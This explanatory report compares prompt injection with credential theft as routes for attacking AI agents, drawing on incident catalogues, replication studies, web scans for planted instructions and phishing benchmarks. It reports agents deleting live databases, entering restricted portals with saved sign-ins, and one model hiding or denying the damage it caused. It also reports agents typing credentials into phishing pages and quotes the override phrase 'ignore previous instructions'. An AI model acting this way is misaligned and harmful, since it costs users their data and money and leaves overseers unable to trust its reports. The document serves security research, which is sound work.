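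Short-lived credentials would have stopped someone from using Cline's token eight days after the issue handler was gone, but they don't stop an attacker who controls a release job from publishing while the job's credentials are still valid. For example, *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker compromised LiteLLM's release pipeline on 21 October 2026, and the pipeline then published another version containing malware that steals credentials.

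## What collections of recorded incidents show

A few hand-picked cases can't show how often attackers use each route, and even in collections of hundreds of incidents, the rules for including an event can decide which route looks more common. In the ROGUE-AI project, for example, Wang and colleagues collected reports of agent failures and rebuilt many of them offline. Prompt injection is the most common cause in their catalogue, but it accounts for only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm.

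### The ROGUE-AI catalogue

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to search the web in six rounds and found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Another agent checked each report against the most detailed source it could open, such as the company's own account. It confirmed 168 incidents as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two was reported under a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

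Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were eligible for the study. In each, an action the agent chose caused the harm, and the team could recreate the incident without training a model. The team excluded incidents caused by failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and those involving agents whose owners meant to do harm.

Models from two companies labelled the root cause of each incident, and a third model decided the label when theirs differed. If a report named several causes, the models chose the one closest to the agent's decision.

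| Root cause | All 199 incidents | 72 incidents in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority: a high-impact action without the approval or limit a person would have needed | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach: the agent went beyond its task | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target, such as the wrong database or amount | 25 | 23 |
| Instruction disregard: the agent broke an explicit rule | 8 | 7 |
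| All other causes, mostly malicious or altered components | 30 | 9 |

The totals differ because 89 of the 199 incidents are attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, and 76 of those are prompt injections. Another 28 incidents come from vendors' evaluations, and 10 are attack campaigns from threat reports.

Of the 72 incidents in the wild, 62 involved no attacker. For example, an OpenClaw assistant lost the user's instruction to only suggest deletions when it shortened its context to save space, and it then deleted more than 200 emails.

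That leaves ten incidents in the wild that involved an attacker. Two were injections, and Wang and colleagues don't give the causes of the other eight. Malicious components may explain many of them, since nine incidents in the wild fall under "all other causes", but an attacker could also exploit an agent with unchecked authority.

Prompt injection makes up 3% of the incidents in the wild but 20% of the attacks in the wild. Its share of attacks could be higher, because the catalogue has four more injections that were neither demonstrations nor incidents in the wild. If all four came from the threat reports, and the ten campaigns in those reports count as attacks in the wild, that share would rise to 6 of 20, or 30%.

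Even the number of attacks is uncertain. When a model relabelled the 72 incidents without access to the original labels, its labels differed from the originals in six cases on whether there was an attacker. Depending on which labels are right, there could have been between 4 and 16 attacks.

The labels also understate the role of permissions, because labellers could choose "unchecked authority" only if no other cause fitted. If planted text made an agent misuse access it should never have had, the incident counts only as an injection.

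### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

A news report can say that an agent deleted a database because of some fault, but it rarely proves that the fault was to blame. Wang and colleagues test such claims by building two versions of the event. The incident condition contains the hazard that the report blames, and the matched control is the same except that it lacks the hazard. They run an agent several times in each and compare how often harm occurs:

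effect of the hazard = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

The Replit agent deleted the live database of a company called SaaStr. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. In the rebuilt version, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search in a demo application during a code freeze. A project file notes that the test and live versions share a database. The tests begin by recreating a table in that database, so an agent that runs them to check its work wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

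Before testing the models, the team ran a script that acted recklessly and required it to cause harm in the incident condition but not in the control. After each session, a program checked whether the records were still there. The team didn't rely on the agents' own accounts, which could be misleading. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the damage in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions across the study.

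Agents built on five current models wiped the live records in about half of the incident sessions overall and in none of the 15 control sessions. This supports the report's explanation, but the rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 60 repeated runs. Two commercial coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, both stopped to ask for permission when tested on the same event.

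To prevent such accidents, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping production credentials in an account the agent can't use, which would have protected the records even from an agent that ran the tests.

### The Medicare portal

According to the *AI Security Incident Tracker* kept by PointGuard AI, a security vendor, an OpenAI agent bypassed the access controls on Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The agent retrieved non-public aggregate health statistics but no patient records, and notification took 84 days.

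In the replication, agents nearly always used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area, but they never entered that area in the controls. In a longer series of repeated runs on a statistics portal, GPT-5.6-luna went beyond its task in 21 of 30 runs.

The tests show that a saved sign-in is enough to lead current models into a restricted area. They can't establish how the real agent got in, because the team couldn't see OpenAI's logs. If it did use a saved sign-in, nobody had stolen the credential or planted an instruction. Counting the case under credentials would then mix an agent's misuse of its access with credential theft.

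### What the 108 replications found

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran each condition three times with each of the five models. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions, compared with at most 1% of control sessions. The rates varied with the cause:

| Type of replication | Number | Lowest harm rate among the five models | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
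| Prompt injection | 43 | 0% | 28% |
| No attacker | 48 | 20% | 31% |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29% | 44% |
| Malicious or altered component | 13 | 49% | 73% |

These groups overlap because an incident with unchecked authority may have no attacker. For every model, injection caused less harm than the replications without an attacker, though the gap was only one percentage point for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with injected text.

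The most famous injections were especially ineffective. Twelve replications of public exploits on real products, including EchoLeak and the GitHub MCP attack, caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. The injected text often reached the model, but the model usually didn't follow it. However, five of the eight exploits that the team later adjusted and ran again worked on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model.

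This is good evidence that current models resist many published attacks, but weaker evidence that they would resist new ones, since an attacker can keep rewriting the text until a model follows it.

The study reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its 108 replications, but in the main runs the five current models reproduced it in 57, or 53%. The other reproductions came from older or weaker models, or from changes to the replications, such as allowing more turns or restoring a product detail that the original report had omitted.

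### How the defences performed

Wang and colleagues also tested defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. They wrote adaptive variants of the attack or hazard to get past some of these defences. The table adds up the sessions of all five models.

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions against the adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model, or labels on untrusted text | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
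| Checks on tool calls, including narrower credentials and spending limits | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Checks on tool calls worked well until the action took a different form. On the statistics portal, one check blocked the use of a saved password on a site the user hadn't named. The adaptive variant instead had a button that reused the saved session, and GPT-5.6-luna pressed it in one of three runs.

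An approval check can prevent more harm if it covers a tool's description rather than just its name. In one replication, an MCP tool's description changed after the user had approved the tool. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it applied to a digital fingerprint of the description, which changes whenever the description does.

Confirmation's perfect result in the table was achieved with a simulated user who approved only actions that the task called for, whereas real users often approve requests without reading them. Confirmation can also interfere with useful work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation and 94 of 234 without a defence, although the other four models finished a larger share with confirmation. The two groups contained different tasks, so neither result cleanly measures how confirmation affects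 task completion.

The results combine narrower credentials with lists of permitted actions and spending limits, so we can't tell how much harm narrower credentials alone would prevent.

Defences against prompt injection can do little about an incident like Replit's, because there was no injected text to detect. A warning after each tool output, naming the hazard and its consequence, worked better. It cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful sessions to 1 of 40 on replications the model had repeatedly failed, but someone must already know about a hazard to write such a warning.

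### The thefts that ROGUE-AI leaves out

ROGUE-AI includes an event only if an agent acted through a tool, so it excludes cases where someone steals an agent's key and uses it directly. Even the theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens would not qualify.

A smaller case happened at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a cloud machine behind a Google sign-in. The AI-written code for the dashboard that controlled the agents had a flaw that silently turned off the sign-in check. The exposed dashboard let attackers steal an API key for METR's account with access to public models. The researcher had no access to METR's most sensitive data, and METR believes the attackers didn't reach any of it.

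This was a real theft of a key from a system that ran agents, but ROGUE-AI's rules exclude it because no agent carried out the theft. The catalogue's figures would be the same however many such thefts reporters had uncovered, so the study can't show that credential theft is rare or that it is less common than prompt injection.

The catalogue can include the theft of a key if the agent itself hands it over. But the root-cause labels don't include stolen or leaked credentials, so if planted text persuaded the agent to reveal its key, the labellers would record the cause as prompt injection.

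Ganesan's five cases have the opposite bias, so neither collection can settle which route is more common.

### Registries with a wider scope

Kumar and colleagues count events in which the AI system was the target, so their registry can include cases of stolen keys. They searched 17 types of source and found 602 candidates, which they reduced to 487 records by merging duplicates. The AI was the target in 69 of these records, and 29 of those involved real harm.

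The 29 include attacks on AI systems other than credential theft. The registry sorts the ways an event can begin into eight families, such as indirect prompt injection and malicious components. Credential theft has no family of its own, so it could be filed under conventional vulnerabilities, misuse or "other", which holds 113 records.

The registry's four classes of event show a similar split between research and harm to the one in ROGUE-AI:

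| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that someone disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

In one of the two disclosed vulnerabilities with real harm, someone used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised package. This seems to be the Cline case. Looking only at the "in the wild" class would miss it.

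A single productive researcher can also change the results. The main analysis covers 336 records in which an agent built on a generative model acted. One independent research site was the first source for 75 of them, none of which involved real harm. Excluding those records raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%. The registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), warns that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked". Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

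The registry's curators include an event only if they have opened a source for it and have a quotation that supports it. Suspicion alone doesn't qualify, and the curators had set aside 52 leads without a usable source. However, they don't investigate whether the source is right, and failed attempts can count as events in the wild.

Other lists are less strict about harm. Arslan (2026), in *AI Agent Vulnerability with 192 Real-life Incidents*, combines security flaws, harmful chatbot answers and exposed data from March 2016 to May 2026. Goal hijack, mostly through prompt injection, is the largest of the security categories. But each event gets only one category, so an injection that stole a token would count as either goal hijack or identity abuse. Weak passwords appear under both identity abuse and data exposure, so the credential cases are hard to count. The events were sorted partly by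 keyword, with hand checks afterward, but some descriptions are still doubtful. For example, Arslan writes that an attacker tricked Cline into pulling a fake package, whereas Cline's own account describes a release published with its token.

PointGuard AI's tracker covers documented incidents and demonstrated vulnerabilities, and lists credential theft among its subjects. CIO Influence reports that the tracker had reached nearly 80 entries. One entry concerns Google's Gemini, which got into three real companies' systems during a security evaluation in May 2026 by guessing passwords and reusing credentials leaked in public repositories. Those credentials weren't the agent's own, and nobody had compromised the agent.

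METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers only cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. Of its 44 cases, 18 come from METR's own evaluations. The list excludes attacks in which someone simply uses a copied key, so it wouldn't help us compare the two routes even if it were complete.

The registries also share sources. EchoLeak and the Replit deletion appear in ROGUE-AI and in the lists by Kumar and colleagues and by Arslan. The lists all show that researchers have published many injections, but their counts partly cover the same publications.

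### What breach investigators record

Firms that investigate break-ins do record stolen credentials, whether or not an agent was involved. The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly report that combines cases from police forces, investigators and national response teams. The latest edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that this edition includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches.

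Verizon's 2025 report, as quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, defines an incident as an event that harms the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information. A breach requires confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorised, so a token left in a public file would not count as a breach if nobody was known to have taken it.

Underhill (2026), in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches and by abusing credentials in 13%. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers targeted attacks that Mandiant, Google's investigation firm, investigated during 2025. Exploits came first at 32%, and stolen credentials accounted for 9%, according to SecurityWeek. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that these percentages cover only the cases where Mandiant could identify how attackers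 got in.

Investigators at Palo Alto Networks, another security company, found that identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of their cases. This figure and Mandiant's 9% could both be right, because Mandiant's covers only how attackers first got in, while a weakness can play a material role at any stage. For example, if an attacker entered through a software flaw, then found an administrator's token and used it to take the data, the case would count toward Palo Alto's figure but not Mandiant's.

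Permission problems also appear in later stages of attacks. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 83% of the incidents in which attackers gained higher privileges involved no exploited vulnerability. CIS, which publishes configuration advice, takes this as a sign that attackers often rely on misconfigurations, excessive permissions and misused credentials.

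Breach reports are therefore good evidence that attackers regularly steal and use credentials. They are much weaker evidence about agents, because their percentages cover every kind of computer system. Their data is also old for this purpose, since Verizon's ends in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December 2025, whereas 136 of the 199 incidents in ROGUE-AI first came to light in 2026. Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI".

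### What organisations say in surveys

Surveys can include incidents that companies never make public, but they often use a looser definition of an incident. Kodathala cites a 2026 survey in which 88% of organisations reported a "confirmed or suspected" security incident involving AI agents in the previous year.

The 88% figure includes organisations that only suspected an incident, and they could make up most of the total. It would be the same whether all of them had confirmed a serious attack, or 5% had confirmed one and 83% had only seen something odd in a log. The figure also doesn't separate stolen keys from injections or accidents, and it counts an organisation with one suspicious event the same as one with fifty thefts.

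Still, the public record contains far fewer incidents than this survey suggests. Wang and colleagues found only 72 eligible incidents in the wild in 22 months. Companies may keep most of their incidents private, or most of the survey's answers may describe minor or suspected events, and both explanations are probably true to some extent.

### Coverage compared

| Source | Size and period | What counts | Do suspected events count? | Does it include a stolen key used without the agent? |
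|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 199 incidents, January 2025 to October 2026 | An agent's action through a tool caused harm or served an attacker | No, each needs verification | No |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 records, 2022 to September 2026 | An agent acted or was the target, or a person acted on its output | Not without a supporting source, but attempts count | Yes, if the AI system was the target |
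| METR | 44 incidents | An agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions | No, only documented cases | No |
| Arslan | 192 incidents, March 2016 to May 2026 | Security flaws, safety failures and exposed data | Flaws count without known harm | Yes, under more than one heading |
| PointGuard AI | Nearly 80 entries, 2025 to 2026 | Documented incidents and demonstrated vulnerabilities | Demonstrations count without known harm | Yes |
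| Verizon | Over 22,000 breaches, November 2024 to October 2025 | Confirmed disclosure of data | Not as breaches | Yes, but with all other systems |
| Mandiant | Its investigations in 2025 | Targeted attacks | Entry routes count only if identified | Yes, but with all other systems |
| Palo Alto Networks | Its own investigations | Cases in which identity weaknesses played a material role | It counts investigated cases | Yes, but with all other systems |
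| Survey cited by Kodathala | One year, reported in 2026 | Agent security incidents that organisations reported | Yes | Possibly, since the figure has no breakdown by cause |

All of these sources depend on someone working out what happened, which can be difficult with agents. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a research agent that produced a report with false information. Its log was detailed enough to rule out a made-up answer or a manipulated web page, which left a poisoned document as the likely cause. But the log didn't record which part of the program had loaded the document, so an analyst still had 1,518 possible places in the code to check.

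An investigator with less time might conclude that the model had made a mistake. Some incidents that Wang and colleagues record as having no attacker could therefore be injections that nobody noticed. Their replications make this less likely as a general explanation, because current models often caused the same harm without any planted text. But the replications can't rule out an injection in a particular case.

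## How often each route is tried and how often it works

Prompt injection has few known victims, but incident records can't show whether this is because of the defence effect OWASP describes, because few attackers try it, or because victims don't notice. Researchers can roughly count attempts by searching the web for planted instructions, and controlled tests show how often attempts work. For credentials, researchers leave decoy keys in exposed places and watch who tries them.

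### Planted instructions on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed cases of planted instructions on 11,722 web pages. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses in an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 telltale phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They also queried two search engines that index internet-connected systems, then checked the matches to remove tutorials and articles about prompt injection.

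The Common Crawl results give a better estimate of how common injections are, because the team used the two search engines to find more examples. In Common Crawl, 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000, had at least one injection.

Site operators placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections. Another 17.6% came from people who supply content to a site, such as employers posting job advertisements. Visitors who wrote comments or forum posts placed the remaining 1.8%. The stranger who plants a bug report for Ana's agent would belong to this last group.

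Many operators wanted to control bots rather than steal. Across all the sources, about 4,100 injections were instructions not to reuse personal or copyrighted material. About 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for example by getting any AI to include a particular word in its reply, and about 1,500 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, website or job candidate. The largest group, about 8,900, was meant to disrupt the model's work, mostly through requests for nonsense such as random numbers. Some injections belong to more than one group. Only 13 were meant to obtain secrets or an agent's system prompt, so the total of 15,387 is a poor measure of how many criminals are at work.

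Google's threat researchers found a similar mixture in other Common Crawl snapshots, which contain two to three billion pages each. They searched for common phrases, used the Gemini model to judge whether the text was out of place, and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion or attempts to keep agents away. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google's team saw little sign of the more advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025.

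Malicious injections in Google's scans rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of cases, so this could be a rise from 25 to 33. Google expects attacks to grow because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of the work.

Some criminals have already moved beyond experimenting with prompt injection. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 seeing an injection meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. The payment scam that Zscaler found posed as software documentation, and Mascellino reports that its operators first raised their pages in search results so that agents would find them. The security company Forcepoint found ten more injections on the web, whose aims included fraud, deleting data and stealing API keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10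 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers both the Google and Forcepoint findings. The headline is fair as a description of attempts, but Google's scans couldn't detect whether any agent had followed the injected instructions.

### Attacks that a phrase search misses

The fake Sentry error reports looked like ordinary advice on fixing a fault, so a search for suspicious phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would probably have missed them. Such searches mostly find the crudest attacks, which are also the ones models can most easily learn to ignore.

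Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Their search could miss disguised text, text in languages other than English and instructions inside images. A malicious site could also show its instructions only to certain agents and give Common Crawl a harmless page. The archive contains few pages that require a login and no private email or support tickets, so it would not include an attack like EchoLeak, which arrives by email.

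The scans are good evidence that advanced attacks were rare on the public web up to early 2026, but much weaker evidence about attacks on a particular company through its inbox.

### How often models obey text found on the web

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

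Small models that read the page as plain text obeyed the hidden instruction most often, in 8% of trials. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that shows the instruction was invisible to human readers, so the model treats it as part of the article. The commercial models of undisclosed size obeyed in 5 of 800 trials. In six trials, a model warned about the injection and followed it anyway.

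Some of the low rates are due to errors, not resistance to the injection. About a quarter of the trials with the server's complete response ended in an error because the text was too long for some models, and a model that produces no summary can't follow the injection.

Summarising a page is also a weaker test than acting on it. A model with no tools can't make a payment, whatever instructions the page contains. An instruction to return random numbers clearly conflicts with a request for a summary, but a coding agent routinely runs commands, so a planted command can look like part of its job. The test could instead overstate how often injection works on real agents, because they may have safeguards that the bare models lacked.

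### Phishing an agent

Phishing means tricking someone into giving an attacker their password, usually through a fake sign-in page. It can also work on agents that handle accounts. The attack starts with text that the agent reads and ends with a stolen credential, even if the owner stored it safely.

*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on copies of 80 real web pages, each with an added popup. The popup presented signing in as a necessary step and linked to a fake sign-in page. A language model wrote the popup's text to suit each page without knowing the agent's task. The researchers gave agents ordinary tasks, such as looking up information, along with invented personal details. They counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the link and typed those details into the fake form.

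The attack succeeded 86% of the time on average across agents built on GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Defences lowered the rate but didn't stop the leaks. Newer models have since replaced most of these four. Each test also sent the agent to a page the attacker already controlled, whereas a real attacker would have to bring the agent to that page, as the scammers in Zscaler's report did by manipulating search results.

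*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) covers more recent models and also checks whether agents can still do legitimate work. It uses fake and genuine sign-in pages for 15 fictional services. In one setting, the user gave the agent a link and asked it to sign in. In the other, the agent sorted an inbox that contained a phishing email or a genuine account notice, without having been asked to sign in anywhere. The leak rate is the share of phishing cases in which the agent submitted account information to the wrong place. The false-refusal rate is the share of genuine cases in which it submitted nothing.

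| Model | Leaks when asked to sign in | False refusals when asked to sign in | Leaks while sorting email | False refusals while sorting email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
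| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

A seventh model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaked most often when asked to sign in, at 76.7%.

In one-eighth of the cases in the first column, the page had the correct address but used an unencrypted connection, which could let someone intercept the password. Many people wouldn't call this phishing. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted the password in 90.6% of these cases, compared with 9.4% of cases with a misspelled address. Leaving out the unencrypted pages would lower the model's overall leak rate from about 31% to about 23%.

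The false refusals in the inbox setting may also make the agents look less useful than they were. The user had only asked for the email to be sorted, so an agent that left a genuine account notice for the user to handle might have been right to do so.

Telling an agent to be careful often reduced both its leaks and the number of genuine tasks it completed. When the user's request sounded cautious, GPT-5-mini leaked much less but also completed far fewer genuine sign-ins. Giving the model a list of the services' official addresses and telling it to check them worked better. When the user had asked it to sign in, this cut GPT-5-mini's leak rate from 71.9% to 22.4%, and the model also completed more genuine tasks. A password manager that fills in a password only at the right address would enforce the same rule outside the model, but Ahmed and colleagues didn't test one.

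### Single and repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If attempts are independent, an attack with a 1% success rate has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With an 8% success rate, the chance is about 57% after only ten attempts.

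Real attempts may not be independent. Suppose 1% of agents always obey a planted paragraph and the rest never do. Showing it to one agent 100 times would still give the attacker only a 1% chance, but showing it once to each of 100 different agents would give a 63% chance of hijacking at least one. An attacker with a single target would therefore gain more by rewriting the text than by repeating it.

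The table compares these tests with Wang and colleagues' replays of public exploits and the attacks on agents trained with PIPETTE, both from earlier sections.

| Test | Attack | Single attempts | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Text found on websites | 1.6% overall, at most 8% | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Replays of 12 public exploits | 2 of 180 sessions (1%) | No separate figure |
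| PIPETTE | Standard attacks, then about 250 rewrites | Almost none | Up to 10% of 40 weak spots |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Phishing when the user asks the agent to sign in | 20% to 77%, depending on the model | Not tested |
| Guo and colleagues | Popup written for each page | 86% on average | At least one success on every page within nine tries |

The nine tries in the last row covered three tasks, each repeated three times with the same popup. The result applies to the agent program Browser-Use. When Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o with two other agent programs, a few pages never produced a successful attack.

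These tests differ too much to rank the models, but they show that current models rarely obey crude or well-known injections and are still fooled fairly often by a plausible request for a password. The low number of victims is therefore probably due less to defences than to how few criminals have tried the more plausible attacks on agents that hold anything valuable, although the tests can't establish how many have.

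### How quickly thieves try a leaked key

In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes setting up fake computers on the internet with files of decoy Amazon cloud keys. The keys couldn't do anything useful, but each one sent an alert when someone tried it. Over six days, an automated tool running from six rented machines took more than 50 of the keys. On 29 August, one machine took 17 sets of keys and within ten seconds was trying to run a model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models.

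The tool looked for keys in the places where AI developers keep them. It requested files from each computer such as `.claude.json`, where Claude Code can save the keys for MCP servers, and the MCP settings of the coding program Cursor. It also disguised its requests as those of an AI company's web crawler to avoid suspicion. Ana's file would be safe from this tool while it stayed on her laptop, because the tool can only request files from machines that offer them over the web.

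CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes a similar experiment in May. Thieves took decoy Amazon keys from a system that looked like AI infrastructure. In six cases they tried a key 30 to 105 seconds after taking it, and in a seventh case after 37 minutes. Sometimes one machine took the key and a machine on another network tried it, so the thieves must have passed keys along automatically. Attempts continued for at least 17 hours after the researchers shut the system down, so removing an exposed file doesn't end the danger.

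Both experiments measure the time from the theft to the first use. An earlier test by Entro, which sells protection for such keys, measured the time from when the keys became public. Cabra reports in *LLMjacking in the Wild* that Entro posted working Amazon keys with limited permissions on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. Someone tried them after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes at the fastest.

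We can't tell from these figures what share of leaked keys thieves use. In a small experiment, CyberDesserts found that 22.2% of the operators who looked for Amazon's credentials file went on to try a key, but that is a share of operators, not of keys. Researchers also put decoys where thieves are likely to look, and thieves may overlook keys buried in ordinary text, such as the apparently unused tokens in Cloudflare's stolen support cases.

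Only 8.8% of the secrets that GitGuardian found in public MCP files were confirmed to work, and a key that doesn't work is useless to a thief. Still, if a working cloud key is in a file with a predictable name on a public server, someone will probably use it before long.

### What thieves do with stolen AI keys

Thieves often use a stolen key to run large models and leave the owner with the bill, which security companies call LLMjacking. In Entro's experiment, the thieves checked how much the account was spending and which models it could use, then tried hundreds of times to run them.

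In 2024, the security company Permiso deliberately leaked a key to its own Bedrock account as an experiment. Attackers tried the key within minutes, but SC Media reports that heavy use began only about 40 days later, when the account handled more than 75,000 prompts. Permiso's Ian Ahl told KrebsOnSecurity (2024) that thieves were using hijacked accounts to run paid sex chat services. Most of the conversations were harmless role-play, but some involved child sexual abuse.

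More recent cases suggest that the thefts can do serious damage. KPMG cites a March 2026 article in The Register about a developer whose stolen Gemini key led to a bill of $82,000. In November 2025, the security company Sysdig observed an attacker use leaked credentials to take full control of an Amazon cloud account in eight minutes, with help from a language model. The attacker also used Bedrock, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*, which relays the case. hrbrmstr suggests that the thieves in the 2026 experiment may have wanted to resell the keys, use the models themselves or find out what else the keys could reach, but no one has confirmed their motives.

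Thieves can also copy the tokens that keep people signed in to AI services. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined data collected by malware from 5,871 machines and released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data contained 561 tokens for Anthropic accounts, of which 164 (29%) hadn't expired by that date. For Google accounts, which cover email and many other services as well as AI, 94% of tokens hadn't expired. These figures measure exposure, since an unexpired token isn't proof that anyone used it.

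Many of these thefts don't compromise an agent. An application that only summarises reviews can hold a Bedrock key, and the thief may just run up a bill. If someone stole the key that Ana's agent uses to reach its model, her company might lose thousands of dollars, but the payment code would stay private unless the key also gave access to the repository. The decoy experiments are therefore strong evidence that criminals look for AI keys, but weaker evidence of how many agents they compromise.

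### Cost to the attacker and risk of detection

Scanning for keys takes very little time or effort. One tool in the CyberDesserts experiment requested 1,139 different files in 19 seconds. Testing a key takes a single request, and the thief learns at once whether the key works.

Posting a malicious comment is just as cheap, but the attacker then has to wait for an agent that reads it, obeys it and has something worth taking. Suppose 10,000 agents read a poisoned page, 1% obey it and one in ten of those can make payments. The attacker would get at most ten payments, and might have paid to push the page up the search results. Careful wording makes agents more likely to obey, and LoginTrap automated the writing with an ordinary language model, so the attack is likely to get cheaper.

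When someone uses a stolen key, the service that accepts it records evidence, including the user's IP address. Amazon's activity log usually takes 5 to 15 minutes to deliver an entry, which may be too late to prevent the first misuse. A company could put a decoy key, which nobody has a legitimate reason to use, next to an agent's real ones and get an alert within seconds if a thief tried it. The same decoy could expose a prompt injection that made the agent hand over its keys, but not one that made it copy private code with a tool it was allowed to use.

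Planted text on a public page is easy to find if it contains a known phrase, but much of it stays up. Khodayari and colleagues looked for copies from a year earlier of pages with injections, and 66% of the pages for which they found one already contained an injection then. A successful injection leaves only permitted actions in the victim's logs, so the recorded total of successful injections is probably too low by an unknown amount.

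Leaked keys are currently the easier choice for a criminal who doesn't care whom he robs, because he can test thousands of them quickly and there is already a use for the ones that work. That would help explain why advanced injections are rare on the web. Someone who wants Ana's payment code in particular may still find it easier to plant a bug report, unless her company has leaked a key.
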